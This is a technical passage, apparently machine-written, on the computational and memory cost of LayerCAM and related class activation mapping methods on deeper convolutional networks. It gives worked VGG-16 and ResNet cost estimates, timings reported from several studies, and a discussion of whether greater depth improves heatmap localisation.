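These results don't cover LayerCAM's fusion, because both studies made LayerCAM maps only from the end of the network. A fused map can still be sensitive to the head. The two-layer version of SVD-Fusion CAM, which keeps negative gradients, had a correlation of only 0.280. LayerCAM's fusion may be less sensitive because it keeps the highest value at each position, so a deep map that barely changes would leave much of the fused map unchanged.

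A low correlation for the fused map would be hard to interpret, because gradients in shallow layers are noisy and noise alone can change a map. A fair test would randomise only the head and compare LayerCAM with HiResCAM, using the same layers and fusion rule for both.

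## What combining layers costs as networks get deeper

LayerCAM, like any gradient-based heatmap method, needs passes through the network, and these take more computation as the network gets deeper. The extra computation for combining layers depends more on which layers the user picks and how the code computes the gradients than on depth.

### Forwards and backwards through VGG-16

Making a fused LayerCAM map requires one forward pass, one backward pass to the shallowest chosen layer, and some computation for each chosen layer to weight the activations and enlarge the map. The table shows how much computation these steps take for VGG-16 and a 224×224 image, using the last convolutional layer of each stage. The backward-pass figures apply when the software computes gradients only for activations, which takes about as many multiplications per layer as the forward pass.

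| Shallowest stage used | Grid | Multiplications in the backward pass | Activations in this stage's layer | Memory at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 14×14 | 0.1 billion | 0.10 million | 0.4 MB |
| Fourth | 28×28 | 1.5 billion | 0.40 million | 1.6 MB |
| Third | 56×56 | 6.1 billion | 0.80 million | 3.2 MB |
| Second | 112×112 | 10.8 billion | 1.61 million | 6.4 MB |
| First | 224×224 | 13.5 billion | 3.21 million | 12.8 MB |

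The forward pass takes about 15.5 billion multiplications. A map from the last layer adds almost none, because the gradient only has to pass back through the fully connected layers. Going back to the first stage brings the total to 29 billion, about 1.9 times as many as for the last-layer map. Stopping at the third stage takes 1.4 times as many. A backward pass of this kind never takes much more arithmetic than the forward pass, so the total stays at about twice that of the last-layer map or less, however deep the network is.

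Weighting the activations takes one multiplication each, or 6.1 million for all five layers, which is 0.02% of the work in the two passes. Enlarging five maps takes about a million more. These operations take up a larger share of the running time than of the arithmetic, because the processor spends most of their running time moving data, but that share is still small.

### One backward pass serves every layer

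The backward pass computes the gradient at each layer from the gradient at the next deeper one:

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^{l}}=\Big(\frac{\partial A^{l+1}}{\partial A^{l}}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^{l+1}}$$

Backpropagation runs backward from the network's output, so it has to compute the gradients at all the deeper stages before it reaches the first. The software only needs to save them.

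Code that loops over the layers and starts a new backward pass for each one repeats the computation through the deeper layers every time. For the five VGG-16 layers, this takes 32 billion multiplications instead of 13.5 billion. If the loop also repeats the forward pass, the total is 109 billion instead of 29 billion. For all thirteen convolutional layers, repeating both passes takes more than nine times the necessary computation. If $n$ layers each need one unit of computation, separate backward passes take $n(n+1)/2$ units instead of $n$, so doubling the depth roughly quadruples the computation.

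In *Winsor-CAM*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025) add up Grad-CAM maps from every convolutional layer and say their method needs a single forward and backward pass. But their pseudocode puts the gradient calculation inside the loop over layers, so a programmer who followed it literally could mistakenly run one pass per layer.

A heatmap for a second class needs its own backward pass because that pass starts from a different class score. Both heatmaps can share the forward pass, so on VGG-16 the second adds 13.5 billion multiplications, about half as many as the first needs.

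### Memory

The five VGG-16 layers hold 6.1 million activations, or 24 MB at 32 bits per number, and their gradients take up another 24 MB. More than half of this memory is used by the first stage, which has the fewest channels but by far the largest grid. Leaving out the first stage saves 26 MB and may reduce map quality only slightly, since adding it barely improved Poly-CAM's score on VGG-16.

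For one image, 49 MB is small compared with the network's weights, which take up about 550 MB. Memory becomes a problem with large batches or large images, since a batch of 32 takes 1.6 GB and doubling an image's height and width quadruples the memory. Software can reduce the peak by making each layer's map as soon as its gradient arrives and then discarding the gradient, so that it holds only one layer's gradients for the maps at a time, at most 12.8 MB here.

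The backward pass also needs information from the layers in between, so software usually keeps their activations in memory. This memory use grows with depth, even if the user makes only five maps.

### Every layer, or one per grid size

ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 show how much the choice of layers matters. Both networks have the same five grid sizes, from 112×112 to 7×7, and the same number of channels at the end of each stage. ResNet-152 just has more blocks. The table compares two ways of choosing layers. The multiplication counts come from He and colleagues, who introduced both networks.

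| | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications in the forward pass | 3.8 billion | 11.3 billion |
| Maps, one layer per grid size | 5 | 5 |
| Activations for these maps | 9 MB | 9 MB |
| Maps, first layer and every block | 17 | 51 |
| Activations for these maps | 25 MB | 56 MB |

The forward and backward passes take three times as long in the deeper network. Storing, weighting and merging the maps takes the same memory and computation as in the shallower network if LayerCAM uses one layer per grid size, but more if it uses a map from every block.

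*CAManim* (Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues, 2023) went furthest in this direction, making a heatmap at every layer of a network and joining the maps into an animation. Using HiResCAM on a Tesla K80, an old graphics processor, this took 17 seconds for AlexNet, 515 for DenseNet-161 and 972 for EfficientNet-B7. AlexNet and EfficientNet-B7 have similar numbers of parameters (61 and 66 million), so the 58-fold difference must come mostly from the number of layers and other design features. The times probably include more than making the heatmaps, because AlexNet averaged 0.26 seconds per layer, and at that rate 17 seconds would cover 64 layers, far more than AlexNet has. Saving an image for each layer may explain some of the extra time.

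Using every layer seems to bring little benefit over using only the deeper ones. When Wall and colleagues applied their method to a DenseNet-121 on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, the mean IoU was 45.0% with the layers of the last dense block, 46.5% with the last two blocks and 46.8% with all layers. On images of intestinal polyps, the last two blocks scored slightly higher than all layers (37.0% against 36.7%). The scores for every choice of layers are optimistic, because the researchers tuned the method separately for each image by comparing the results with the true outline.

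### Methods that run the network once per channel

Score-CAM scales much worse because it runs the network once for each channel. VGG-16 has 512 channels in its last convolutional layer, so one map takes 512 forward passes, or about 500 times the arithmetic of Grad-CAM. Covering all thirteen convolutional layers would take 4,224 passes, about 2,100 times the work of a gradient-based method, which needs one forward and one backward pass for the same layers.

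If the user includes every block, a deeper network has more channels to test, and each test takes longer. ResNet-152 has about three times as many channels to test as ResNet-50, and each test takes three times as long, so the total time rises about ninefold.

Ablation-CAM removes one feature map at a time and measures how much the class score falls. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) criticises it for needing one run per feature map, as Score-CAM does. These runs can take less computation than Score-CAM's, since removing a feature map changes only the layers after it. For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, each run needs only the fully connected layers. The advantage is smaller for shallow layers, because most of the network comes after them.

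The 2026 review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* describes two ways to save time. Ablation-CAM++ tests groups of feature maps together, and ReciproCAM masks positions in the feature maps instead of whole channels. Masking one position at a time takes 49 runs on a 7×7 grid but 3,136 on a 56×56 grid, so ReciproCAM saves the least time on the fine grids that multi-layer methods are meant to use.

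### Measured times

The *SVD-Fusion CAM* study timed several methods on a single NVIDIA T4 GPU, using EfficientNet-B1 and 240×240 brain scans. The times are averages over 30 images and include the forward and backward passes.

| Method | Layers | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 916 ms |
| LayerCAM | 1 | 916 ms |
| SVD-Fusion CAM | 1 | 968 ms |
| SVD-Fusion CAM | 2 | 944 ms |
| Score-CAM | 1 | 7,496 ms |

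LayerCAM used only the deepest layer here, so its 916 ms doesn't include the time needed to combine layers. The two-layer SVD-Fusion CAM gives a better estimate because its backward pass reaches the 30×30 grid. It took 3% longer than Grad-CAM. But the times varied between images by 140 to 190 ms, so an average over 30 images is uncertain by about 30 ms, which is as large as the difference. The two-layer version was also faster than the one-layer version, which is hard to explain except as noise.

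If Score-CAM ran the network once for each of the last layer's 1,280 channels, a forward pass took less than 6 ms. Batching images shortens each pass, but that is unlikely to explain why one forward and one backward pass took 916 ms. Most of that time probably went on setting up the calculation. If so, the extra 3% understates how much a longer backward pass adds to the time for the passes themselves, and Score-CAM's eightfold disadvantage would be much larger in more efficient software.

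Other measurements support this. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) reports an average of 0.023 seconds for Grad-CAM and 3.378 seconds for Score-CAM, nearly 150 times as long. In *F-CAM* (2021), LayerCAM took 3.2 to 18.2 ms on three networks with a Tesla P100 graphics processor, while IS-CAM, an extension of Score-CAM, took 30 to 99 seconds. The LayerCAM times may leave out the forward pass, because the same comparison lists only 0.2 to 0.3 ms for a version of the original CAM, which is too short to run any of these networks.

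Some common options add more computation than extra layers do. According to *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, the documentation of pytorch-grad-cam, one of the library's smoothing options multiplies the run time by six because it makes a heatmap for each of six flipped or rescaled versions of the image. Backpropagating to the first stage of VGG-16 less than doubles the arithmetic.

### What greater depth buys

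A deeper network might be worth the extra computation if it produced better heatmaps. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) tested this with 11 models: ResNets with 18 to 101 layers, DenseNets with 121 to 201 layers, and two vision transformers. The tasks were recognising COVID-19 in chest X-rays, classifying photographs of pets into two groups, and detecting a pneumothorax (collapsed lung).

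Each heatmap was compared with an outline of the animal or the diseased area, using two measures. If the outline contains N pixels, the first measure is the share of the heatmap's N hottest pixels that fall inside it. The second checks whether positive heat lies inside the outline and negative heat outside.

Of 90 tests for an effect of model size, 42 showed a significant difference, and the largest model ranked first in only 11 of these. Each family had two to four models, so a random ranking would put the largest first in a quarter to a half of cases. The differences were mostly very small.

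However, the study did not test LayerCAM or any other method that combines layers. Four of its five methods assign importance values to pixels or patches of the image, and the fifth is Grad-CAM on the last layer. The results for Grad-CAM alone are slightly more favorable to deeper networks. Among the convolutional networks, the largest came first in four of the six significant Grad-CAM comparisons. On the pet photographs, the share of the hottest pixels inside the outline was 37% for ResNet-18 and 41% for ResNet-101. Pretraining helped more, with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reaching 46%, compared with 37% for one trained from scratch.

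ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 both end in a 7×7 grid, so the added depth could not make these Grad-CAM maps finer. This limit matters most for the pneumothorax images, where the outlined area covers 1.4% of the image on average, or about 0.7 cells. On these images, Grad-CAM scored between 1% and 2.4% on every network, close to the 1.4% expected from random heat. By the cell-counting rule, a finer layer should help here. But the pixel-level methods scored at most about 3%, so the coarse grid can't be the only problem. The networks may have relied on evidence outside the outlined areas.

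It is therefore still unclear whether depth helps or harms LayerCAM's shallow maps. Greater depth could make the gradients noisier, although a ResNet's shortcuts should limit this. Comparing ResNet-50 with ResNet-152 would be a good test, since both offer the same five grid sizes and differ only in depth.
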